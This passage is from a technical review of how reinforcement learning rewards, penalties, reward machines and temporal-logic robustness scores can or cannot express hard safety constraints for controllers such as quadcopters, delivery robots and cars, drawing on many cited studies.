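The necessary penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. They tried three rewards, keeping the satellite and the definition of failure the same. When they rewarded the satellite only for resting at its target position, any failure penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near that position at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. When they subtracted reward for high speed and thruster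 use, the penalty had to be 136.

In some random environments, no policy can avoid all risk. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for the penalty that makes the optimal policy minimize the chance of ending in an unsafe state. In their simplest example, a safe goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and each step costs 1. The penalty for the unsafe state must exceed 2, or an optimal policy can take the shorter path to the unsafe state. In general, the penalty is the range of the rewards times the longest expected time to the end of a run, divided by a measure of how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. The last two quantities are hard to estimate from experience, so their algorithm instead uses the highest and lowest returns the learner has predicted so far.

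All of these results describe optimal policies, and training may not find one. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues used the length of an episode, 150 or 400 steps, in place of the number of states, which gives penalties of roughly 420 and 1,500. Their trained programs stayed safe in every scenario they tested, including from starting conditions not used in training. But one scenario required a network with twice as many units per layer before the result was safe, and in two others an existing method made more use of the experimental controller. The team also evaluated the networks after each round of training and chose among those that had behaved safely, so the safety was not due to the penalty alone. Massiani and colleagues say that their proof does not hold for neural networks, where changing the estimated value of one state also changes the estimates for others. They do not settle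 whether a finite penalty is always enough in that case.

### What a heavy penalty does to training

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty could choose an enormous one, but this makes learning harder in practice, even though it does no harm in theory. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that training took longer with larger penalties in a small grid world containing lava. According to *CSPO*, large weights can also make the learning signal noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

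In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for large actions to a set of standard simulated control tasks. When the penalty had a high weight, the ordinary learning algorithm often minimized its actions instead of doing the task. In a separate experiment with a mobile robot, they found that a collision penalty mainly discouraged exploration and did not improve the final policy, so they left it out. To address the problem with heavily weighted penalties, they trained on the task alone first and added the other reward terms later. For cars, Knox and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods lead to more violations early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

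Penalties can also lead an agent to end a run early. Suppose a quadcopter loses 1 point for every second it flies too close to a wall, and flying through a narrow corridor would keep it too close for 100 seconds. If a crash loses 50 points and ends the run, then without discounting, crashing at once is better than losing 100 points in the corridor. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn about this effect and the opposite one, in which an agent puts off finishing a task to collect more bonuses.

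*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a related problem in training a robot. The training method converts constraint violations into a chance of ending the run. The higher that chance, the more it reduces every reward at that step, including negative rewards. If a violation raises the chance to 50%, a power-use penalty of 4 shrinks to 2. High power use tends to accompany violations, so the penalty is often weakened when power use is high. The paper's solution is to make every reward term positive, rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high use.

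### Finding the weight by trial and error

Designers who cannot calculate a weight have to search for one, and testing each guess takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues give several reasons why the search is difficult. A weight has no meaning on its own, since it only compares quantities that may have different units. Its effect is often nonlinear, a value that works for one task may fail on another, and several weights have to be chosen together. A limit such as "below 3 m", by contrast, is in the same units as the quantity it restricts.

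In one of their experiments, a network for recognizing handwritten digits could use at most half of its connections. They tried seven penalty weights before the network came within one percentage point of that limit. A designer who only needed to meet the limit could have stopped after the first two runs, because one of them used 25% of the connections and classified 99.97% of the training images correctly, compared with 99.99% for the final choice.

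Missing the limit did more harm in their second experiment, where a simple classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or higher. The most accurate run that met the limit was 74% accurate, while a method that adjusts the weight during training met the limit almost exactly with 84% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

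Roy and colleagues measured how the search grows with the number of requirements. They trained a simulated agent, of the kind a video game might use for a character, to reach a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination:

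| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

Each run took 3 million steps, so the largest search used about a billion. A fourth requirement would have needed 2,401 runs.

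These results from 2022 show that searching a grid of weights becomes impractical after only a few requirements, but suitable weights may still exist. The grid was coarse, so a good combination could lie between the values tried. A run could also fail because the learning algorithm did not find the best policy for its reward. In addition, all three requirements allow some violations, and a fixed penalty is weakest for such requirements even in theory.

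Even so, all eight teams of driving researchers that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on legged robots, also describes fixed weights as the product of careful tuning, by hand or by automated search. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) report in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that developers who fine-tune large language models also commonly set the weights by hand and keep them fixed. One system described in the paper scores answers for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and gives all four a weight of 1. A point gained on politeness can then offset a point lost on safety.

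In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from a random pose. They first tried five reward functions, each combining a term for the robot's pose with a penalty for falling, but none got the simulated robot upright. When they dropped the reward and used only constraints on the final pose and on falling, with weights that the algorithm adjusted during training, the robot stood up. A version with three more constraints also worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses they tried.

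The failure of all five reward designs does not prove that no reward function could work, and Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that it does. They did not search over the weights, and they set the fall penalty to −1 in all five designs, so the experiment compares a few sensible guesses with a method that tunes itself.

The constraints did not hold perfectly either. The robot's body was never supposed to touch the floor, but in simulation its contact rate was still 0.6% with the full set of constraints. Constraints remove the need to choose weights by hand, but the designer still has to think of every requirement. Without a limit on how fast the legs could swing, one version reached 8.9 radians per second, and adding a limit of 2 brought the maximum down to 1.1.

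### Keeping the requirement visible

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can test the requirement "The model must produce no unsafe responses", and changing "no" to "few" obviously relaxes it. If the requirement exists only as a penalty, a developer can relax it by lowering a weight, which looks like ordinary tuning. The model may then become slightly more helpful but give a few unsafe answers, a trade that nobody explicitly agreed to.

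This is a good argument for writing the requirement down, but it doesn't determine how to train the controller. A team can still train with penalties, as long as the penalty is not the only record of the requirement. For example, the team can publish a separate limit that the finished controller must meet, much as Ghosh and colleagues tested reward-trained controllers against formulas.

### Preferences that can be traded

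Many things designers care about have no natural limit, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are often the better choice for these. A delivery drone should be quiet, for example, but no noise level separates acceptable flights from unacceptable ones. A hard limit would reject a flight slightly over it, even if that flight was much faster, and would give no credit for further reductions in noise below it. Ishihara and colleagues likewise say that their constraint-only method is a poor fit for tasks such as walking as fast as possible, and suggest combining constraints with a reward.

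Trading safety against other goals can be reasonable. Knox and colleagues describe a car whose reward includes both fuel costs and collisions. The fuel term could discourage the car from accelerating out of danger, but with correct weights this would hardly ever happen, because avoiding a collision is worth far more than the fuel. Anyone who lets a car onto a public road also accepts some risk of a crash.

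A designer who can say how much risk is acceptable can also use that figure to calculate the penalty. Suppose the delivery company would accept the risky route, with its advantage of 2, only if it led to breaches on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The penalty for a breach should then be 2/0.001, or 2,000.

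## Can any reward function express a hard constraint exactly?

The penalty of 2,000 is right only while the risky route's advantage stays at 2. A more elaborate reward might do better, because a reward can depend on anything that happens during a run and need not be a fixed price per breach. Whether it can match a hard constraint exactly depends on what the two have to agree on:

- The verdict on each trajectory: the return shows whether the run satisfied the formula.
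- The best policy: a policy with the highest expected return is also a best choice under the constraint.
- The ranking of all policies: of any two policies, the one with the higher expected return is also the better one under the constraint.

A reward function can easily separate flights that comply with a constraint from flights that break it. Suppose the quadcopter receives −1 for every second in which it breaks the altitude rule and 0 otherwise. Its return is zero if the flight complied and negative if it did not, with or without discounting. But a learning algorithm maximizes the average return over many flights. As with a limit on average cost, a policy that breaks the rule briefly on every flight can therefore score better than one that breaks it for a long time on one flight in 100.

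Agreement on the best policy can also be a weak requirement. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. But a designer who already knew the policy would not need to train it. Skalse and Abate mainly study rankings of policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to put the imperfect ones in the right order. This standard is sensible for training but strict, since a designer who would reject any controller that breaks the rule does not need to rank the controllers that break it.

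### Runs that end

For finite runs, a simple reward achieves all three kinds of agreement if the constraint ranks policies by their probability of compliance. The reward is 0 until the end of the flight, then 1 if the flight satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, each flight's return equals this final reward, so the expected return is the probability of satisfying the formula. A policy that complies on 97% of flights has an expected return of 0.97.

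This reward needs a memory because an ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, and the aircraft's final height and charge do not show whether it flew too high five minutes earlier. A reward machine provides that memory. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward machine as having a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a rule for updating the memory after each step, and a rule that sets the reward from the memory and the current step.

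The altitude rule needs two memory states, "kept" and "broken". The machine starts in "kept", moves to "broken" the first time the aircraft is too high on a low battery, and stays there. The learner treats the memory as part of the system's state, alongside height and charge. The reward then depends only on the current step of this enlarged system, so standard algorithms apply.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a similar construction for every formula that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. The memory this needs can be large. For example, checking "land within ten minutes" ten times a second requires a counter that goes up to 6,000.

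The final reward differs from the strictest kind of hard constraint, which must hold on every run, in how it treats policies that sometimes fail. The constraint rules out both a policy that complies 97% of the time and one that complies half the time, but the first earns a much higher expected reward. If some policy always complies, both approaches select it. If none does, no policy satisfies the constraint, but maximizing the expected reward still selects the policy most likely to comply.

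### What rewards without memory miss

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. A set of acceptable policies is the closest to a hard constraint, since it divides policies into those that pass and those that fail. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

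"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever that is. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward function gives all four a higher value than every other policy.

In a smaller example, a system has two states and two actions, and the policy must choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If a reward function makes both optimal, the two actions are equally good in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are optimal as well. When each step is rewarded separately, the right choice in one state cannot depend on the choice in the other.

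Adding the robot's last move to the state solves the grid problem, because the reward function can then penalize turning. The result therefore applies to Markov rewards in a given state space, and designers can often get around it by adding information to the state.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small systems, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Real safety rules are not random sets of policies, so these results don't show how often a real rule would lack a suitable reward.

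Another of their results matters more for controllers that face uncertain conditions. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know environment parameters such as wind or friction may therefore be unable to choose one reward that is right for every case.

### What discounting does

Discounting causes a different problem, which memory does not solve. Suppose a machine should stay safe forever and receives a reward of 1 for each safe step until it fails. With γ = 0.9, a machine that never fails has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Compare two policies:

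- One is certain to fail after 100 safe steps. Its return is 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰), or about 9.9997.
- The other fails at once with probability 1% and is otherwise safe forever. Its expected return is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

The policy that is certain to fail has the higher return. Penalizing failure instead of rewarding safe steps ranks the two policies the same way. With a penalty of 1, the certain failure lowers the expected return by about 0.00003 after discounting, while the 1% risk lowers it by 0.01.

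Raising the discount factor only postpones the problem. The certain failure has the higher return whenever it happens late enough that γ raised to the number of safe steps is below 0.01:

| Discount factor | Safe steps after which certain failure beats the 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |

For a mission with a known maximum length, a designer can choose a discount factor high enough to make the distortion small. If every run has the same length and the only reward comes at the end, discounting does no harm because it shrinks every return by the same factor.

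Alur and colleagues proved that, in general, no discounted reward avoids this problem for goals without a deadline. In their setting, the designer knows the states, the actions and the formula but not the transition probabilities. The designer must choose a reward whose optimal policies maximize the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. For the formula "eventually reach the goal", they constructed a small system in which every discounted reward fails for some transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

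The proof can be sketched with a robot that can go through a door or wait at a gate. If the door always leads to the goal and the gate never opens, the reward must give the door a higher return by some margin. Suppose the probabilities then change slightly, so that the door occasionally leads to a dead end and the gate has a tiny chance of opening at each step. A robot that waits at the gate will eventually get through with probability 1, so waiting is now the better policy. But the returns have hardly changed, because nearly all the weight is on the early steps, when the gate almost certainly stays shut. If the change in probabilities is small enough, the door still has the higher return.

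Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof works for safety, as the 9.9997 example suggests. An important exception is when some policy never breaks the rule. If the only reward is a penalty for breaking it, that policy has a return of exactly zero, and any policy that might break the rule has a negative return, whatever the discount factor. The reward function and the constraint therefore have the same best policies. They still rank other policies differently, since a policy that is certain to fail after 10,000 steps has a return so close to zero that a learner could easily settle on it.

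The theorem also assumes that the designer does not know the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues describe methods that give the right optimal policy once the discount factor is high enough, but the threshold depends on these probabilities, which the learner does not know.

### Averaging over an endless run

The limit-average reward is the average reward per step over a run that never ends, with every step counted equally instead of discounted. For safety, a reward machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on. A run that fails after 100 steps averages 100/t over its first t steps, which tends to zero as t grows, while a run that never fails averages 1. The policy that is certain to fail therefore scores 0, and the policy with a 1% risk scores 0.99. Alur and colleagues proved that this construction works for every safety rule of the form "always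 stay in the permitted states" and every goal of the form "eventually reach this state", with the same machine in every environment.

They also found that no single machine of this kind works in every environment for the formula "b happens infinitely often". They gave the machine only the truth value of b at each step, not the underlying state. Because any such machine has finite memory, they could always construct a run in which b keeps recurring forever, but so rarely that the average reward is barely higher than if b had stopped happening. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could succeed.

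*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) settled the question by showing that, for every formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) and for a larger class of requirements, some reward machine has limit-average optimal policies that also maximize the probability of satisfying the requirement. The machine records the transitions it has observed and uses them to identify groups of states in which the system could stay forever while satisfying the requirement. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the system follows a course that keeps it in such a group. A policy with close to the best average reward also has close to the best probability of satisfying the requirement. However, the machine's memory can grow exponentially.

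The same paper shows that memory is essential with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay on the road forever or make a detour to the station. Under a limit-average reward without memory, one visit has no effect on the average, so a car that never visits scores the same as a car that visits once and then stays on the road. A machine that counts the visits can give a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

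### Safety alongside another goal

Designers usually want a machine that obeys the rule and also does its job well, and a formula alone is poor at expressing the second part. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of policies they can produce. It points out that an LTL formula cannot rank three policies as best, middle and worst if neither the policies nor the environment involves chance, because each policy then produces a single run, which scores either 0 or 1. An ordinary reward can easily rank the three.

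A reward function cannot always express the goal of maximizing one quantity once another passes a threshold. With a 1% limit on breaches, the delivery robot does best by mixing its two routes. The mixture should rank above the safe route because it earns more (8.4 against 8), and above the risky route because the risky route exceeds the limit. But the expected return of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected returns of its parts, so it can never be higher than both. This rules out every reward for the two routes, including the penalties discussed earlier and rewards with memory.

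Skalse and Abate proved a general result for Markov rewards. If a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of policies given by several objectives, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. A threshold objective generally can't be written as a weighted sum, so it has no equivalent Markov reward except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy passes the threshold or when both rewards rank all policies the same way. They proved a similar result for strict priority, where the second goal only breaks ties on the first.

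Their list of exceptions is slightly too broad. It includes any threshold that no policy can do better than, on the grounds that no policy then satisfies the constraint. But a perfectly safe policy satisfies a limit of zero breaches, even though no policy can do better than zero.

The delivery robot shows that rewards fail there as well. If the robot also has a slow safe route that earns 5, then under a limit of zero, any policy that ever takes the risky route should rank below the slow route. At the risky route's breach rate of 5%, a penalty of 1,000 per breach lowers its return from 10 to −40, so the best policy is the safe route that earns 8, as it should be. But a policy that takes the risky route on one trip in 100, and the safe route that earns 8 otherwise, has an expected return of 7.52, which ranks it above the slow route. A larger penalty does not fix this, because a policy that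 takes the risky route even more rarely would still rank above the slow route. So the large penalties that Massiani and colleagues and Miller and colleagues derived can make the right policy optimal without ranking the others correctly.

Chance constraints pose a similar problem. Subramani and colleagues show that no way of scoring trajectories and averaging the scores can express "reach this outcome with at least 50% probability, and more than that is no better". Any scoring that makes the outcome worth pursuing also makes a 60% probability of reaching it better than 50%.

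### The reward hypothesis

Many reinforcement learning researchers regard reward as a fully general way to state goals. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what someone's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold.

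They started from four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced for choices under uncertainty. The choices are between lotteries, which here means probability distributions over histories:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
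- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that everything else stays the same.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function, which gives each history a number so that lotteries with higher expected utility are better. The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in the history's utility at that step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, which is constant.

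Such a reward may require complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues added a fifth condition. When the same step comes before two possible futures, the strength of preference between them must be multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that step. This factor serves as the discount. They proved that a Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

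An absolute priority on safety violates continuity. Suppose someone prefers a fast trip without a crash to a slow trip without a crash, and prefers either to a crash. Continuity requires them to accept some small chance of a crash in exchange for the faster trip. If the fast trip is worth 8, the slow trip 5 and a crash −1,000, the break-even chance is 3/1,008, or about 0.3%. Making the crash a thousand times worse shrinks that chance by roughly the same factor, but never to zero. Someone who won't accept any chance of a crash to go faster has preferences that no expected reward can represent.

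Limits on average cost can violate independence. With a 1% limit, the delivery robot should choose the safe route over the risky one. Now suppose a dispatcher sends the robot along the safe route on four out of five trips, picked at random, and the robot chooses the route only on the rest. Choosing the risky route now leads to breaches on exactly 1% of all trips, which the limit allows, and earns 8.4, while choosing the safe route earns 8. The robot should therefore choose the risky route, although neither route has changed. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their account of goals.

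A defender of rewards can argue that this counts against the constraints, because it is strange for the acceptable risk on one trip to depend on other trips where the robot had no choice. An absolute priority is also hard to follow in practice. If every trip carries some risk, however small, any reduction in risk outweighs any amount of useful work, so the robot should never leave the depot. Anyone who lets it leave has implicitly accepted a break-even chance.

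These are good arguments about preferences between known risks, but they are less convincing about specifications. A company with a yearly accident budget may reasonably care about the total over all trips, and so reject independence. Continuity doesn't apply to the requirement that Ghosh and colleagues test, that the formula hold for every permitted w, because it involves no probabilities and therefore no lotteries. A designer can insist that a car stop in time for every sensor error up to a stated size, and still accept that larger errors sometimes happen. The constraint then describes what the controller must handle, and the designer decides how much risk to accept when choosing the permitted set.

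### What a learner can find out from samples

Even when a suitable reward exists, an algorithm without access to the transition probabilities has to find a good policy by trying actions. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a margin ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

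Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether it holds. "Stay below 3 m for the next 1,000 steps" is learnable, but "always stay below 3 m" and "eventually reach the pad" are not.

They explain the negative half with two environments that look almost identical. A robot in a starting state has two actions. One leads to a good state with a small probability p, the other leads to a bad state with the same probability, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the robot leaves the starting state, it has no evidence about which environment it is in, and any policy that does well in one does badly in the other. To succeed in both with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs at least

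ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is always enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for 90% reliability rose steeply as p fell.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety formulas are not learnable in this sense, and traced the difficulty to the formulas' sensitivity to small changes in transition probabilities. If a robot standing on a ledge never slips, it satisfies "always stay on the ledge" with probability 1. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at each step, it is certain to fall eventually, so that probability drops to 0. Much smaller chances of slipping have the same effect, and no realistic number of observations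 can reliably distinguish them from zero. The discounted return changes far less. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per safe step, a one-in-a-million chance of slipping lowers it only from 100 to about 99.99.

Discounted rewards are learnable because the distant future hardly affects them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is learnable if, for any desired precision, some finite number of initial steps determines its value to that precision. Discounted rewards meet this condition, with or without a reward machine. The same insensitivity to the distant future prevents them from expressing a constraint that must hold forever.

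A designer can still get some guarantees for rules without a deadline. According to Yang and colleagues, one existing algorithm gives a PAC guarantee if the designer can state the smallest nonzero transition probability in the system. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't require knowing this probability. Its algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with γ increasingly close to 1. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies, but it cannot detect when it has reached that point.

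Real machines run for a finite time, so a deadline is usually available and the positive result applies. However, that result guarantees only a policy close to the best. If the best policy always obeys the altitude rule and ε is 0.01, the learned policy may break the rule on one flight in 100. The learner may also break it many times while collecting samples.

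## What happens when the robustness score is used as the reward?

A final reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for failure doesn't tell a learning algorithm how close a failed run came to complying. A quadcopter that exceeds its altitude limit by 1 cm gets the same 0 as one that exceeds it by 40 m. The score that a formula assigns to a run, usually called the robustness score, distinguishes the two, so researchers have tried using it as the reward. The designer writes the formula and software turns it into a reward, which in principle leaves no penalty weights to tune.

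Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used the robustness score as the reward for training robot arms. Their logic resembles STL but does not require a time limit on every operator, because tasks such as putting a beer in the fridge seldom have exact deadlines. In the simpler of two simulated tasks, an arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the harder one, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared the robustness score with two other rewards, a fixed number of points for each goal or collision and a weighted sum of distances whose weights came from a grid search. The distance reward matched the robustness score on the simpler task, but the robustness score did much better on the harder one, where the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed points.

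Those simulations compared the policies by robustness score, which favours the policy trained on it. A test on a real robot avoided this problem. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster without touching the table or the toaster, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. The policy trained on the robustness score succeeded in all 10 trials, while the policy trained on a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper.

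Li and colleagues still had to rescale the gripper's position by hand, because it ran from 0 to 100 and would otherwise have outweighed the other conditions. During training, they also removed the toaster, let the arm pass through the space it had occupied, and penalized it more the deeper it went. The rule against touching the toaster was therefore a penalty during training, even though it came from a formula.

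### Waiting until the end of the run

The toast robot received one number for each run of 100 steps. If the arm strayed into the toaster's space at step 90, that number did not show which earlier movements led to it. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh object that such a score influences every state in the run equally. They cut the run into short windows and give each step the score of its window from that step on. Suppose a quadcopter's margins below a 3 m limit are 1.0, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6 m in a five-step window. The first four steps get −0.2, because the violation happens at or after each of them, and the fifth gets 0.6.

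One test of this used a cart that balances a pole. The usual reward gives a point for each step in which the pole stays nearly upright and the cart stays on its track. Agents often learn to let the cart drift slowly, since the run ends before it reaches the edge. The formula instead required the cart to come almost to rest repeatedly and to stay within tighter limits. The agent trained on window scores learned to balance the pole for longer, and did so earlier in training.

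However, a short window can change the requirement. In a second test, the formula required a quadcopter to get within 5 cm of a target in 5 seconds, but each window covered only half a second (100 steps of 5 milliseconds). A quadcopter that will arrive after 4 seconds satisfies the formula, yet its early windows all score below zero. The scores still rise as it gets closer, which guides it towards the target, but their sign no longer shows whether the flight satisfies the formula.

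One way around this is to train on short formulas and keep the long ones for evaluation. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) does this for a simulated car. The formulas that affect the car's reward cover at most 10 steps, such as "too close to the car in front for 10 steps". Formulas that cover 100 steps are used only to evaluate its driving.

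### Remembering the past

Like the final reward for compliance, the robustness score depends on earlier states, so the learner needs a memory of them. The simplest method is to give it recent states along with the current one, but this quickly becomes impractical. With only 10 possible positions, a history of six steps has a million possible values.

Most of that history is unnecessary. For "always below 3 m", the smallest margin so far is enough, and for "eventually reach the pad", the best score so far is enough. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds such running minima and maxima automatically from formulas in a related logic without clock times. Once a run breaks a pure safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less at every remaining step. If the fixed reward is zero, a run that breaks the formula just before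 the end loses very little, because it keeps the reward it has already collected. In the paper's formal model, the learner's state includes the monitor's stage but not the stored minima and maxima, so the reward can still depend on something the learner cannot observe.

Reward machines, which track a run's progress, can also use STL formulas as triggers. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used one formula for each stage of a grid-world task in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door. On a 12 by 12 grid, their agents needed 27 steps on average, compared with 926 for agents trained on the environment's own reward. That reward came only when the door opened, so some of the improvement probably comes from treating the key as a separate stage, which does not require STL.

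The designer of such a machine still sets the rewards. In another of their tasks, a cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 points per step and never went on to B. Another formula fixed this by ending the episode if the cart stayed on A's side of the track for 300 steps. The agents in all 10 training runs then learned the whole task.

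### Learning from the worst moment

The ordinary score also has the shadowing problem when used as a reward, because only the worst condition at the worst moment affects it. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because it concentrates training on whatever most limits the robot's score. Other researchers use an averaging or smoothed score instead.

Singh and Saha compared several of these scores on simulated robots. They computed the score over a short stretch of recent steps and used it as the reward at each step. One robot, Hopper, has a single leg and must move forward without falling. These are the results over 100 test runs:

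| Score used for training | Distance covered | Average ordinary score | Runs that stayed safe throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 12.1 m | 0.68 | 99 |
| Arithmetic and geometric means | 12.7 m | 0.58 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.02 m | −0.26 | 0 |
| Singh and Saha's score | 17.3 m | 0.69 | 100 |

A sound score is neither necessary nor sufficient for good training. The score based on means is sound, but the robot trained with it broke the safety rule in every run. The best robot was trained with Singh and Saha's score, which can be positive for a run that breaks the rule. Averages can also hide violations. In the second row, the ordinary score, averaged over the steps of each run, was well above zero, although every run had at least one unsafe step.

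Safety alone can also be a misleading measure of success. A simulated swimmer trained with the ordinary minimum-based score stayed safe in all 100 runs but drifted 1.6 m backwards. With Singh and Saha's score, it swam 7.2 m forwards and stayed safe in 99 runs.

### A reward machine with clocks

Formulas with deadlines need more memory than a running minimum. If a robot has to return to a region within one second each time it leaves, several deadlines can be active at once. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates STL formulas into a machine that keeps a list of clocks, each with a share of the reward. The shares add up to 1. At each step, the learner receives a fixed amount multiplied by the total share that is on course to satisfy the formula. When a deadline passes unmet, the learner permanently loses that deadline's share.

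The machine also rewards safety margins by treating each measurement as slightly uncertain. In an example from the paper, a robot must stay between positions 3 and 5 and return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The full reward is 0.1 per step:

- At position 3.1, just inside the region, the machine counts the robot as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of the 40% starts a deadline, and the other half stays available for later departures. A share of 0.8 is on course, so the reward is 0.08.
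- After 0.9 time units, the robot is at 5.0, exactly on the edge, and counts as half inside. Half of the first deadline's share of 0.2 counts as having returned in time. A second deadline starts, also with a share of 0.2, and the reward is 0.07.
- After another 0.3 units, the robot is at 3.8, well inside. It meets the second deadline, but the first has expired with a share of 0.1 still waiting. The reward is 0.09 and can never return to 0.1.

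The robot never actually left the region. It lost a tenth of its future reward for staying too close to the edge.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the machine on five simulated systems: a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, one position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the position to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. Training lasted 400,000 steps and was repeated five times, and each evaluation used 100 runs of up to 500 steps.

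The baselines used the robustness score as the reward at every step. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions as memory, and another used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. Without the deadline, the policies trained with the machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%, and they beat the baselines on every system except one of the arms, where the baselines were competitive. With the deadline, the baselines did much worse, while the policies trained with the machine had optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. Policies trained with a version of the machine that treated measurements as exact satisfied the formula about as often, but generally with smaller margins.

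These are good results for a difficult class of formulas. However, the baselines differed from the machine in both memory and reward, so the experiments don't show which difference mattered more.

### A safe tube that moves through time

Jagabathula and colleagues remove the formula from training altogether. Before training starts, a separate program computes a tube, which is a ball or box that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a ball, the reward at each step is

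k × (radius − distance from the centre),

where k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, negative outside and highest at the centre. The policy needs to know only the current state and the time.

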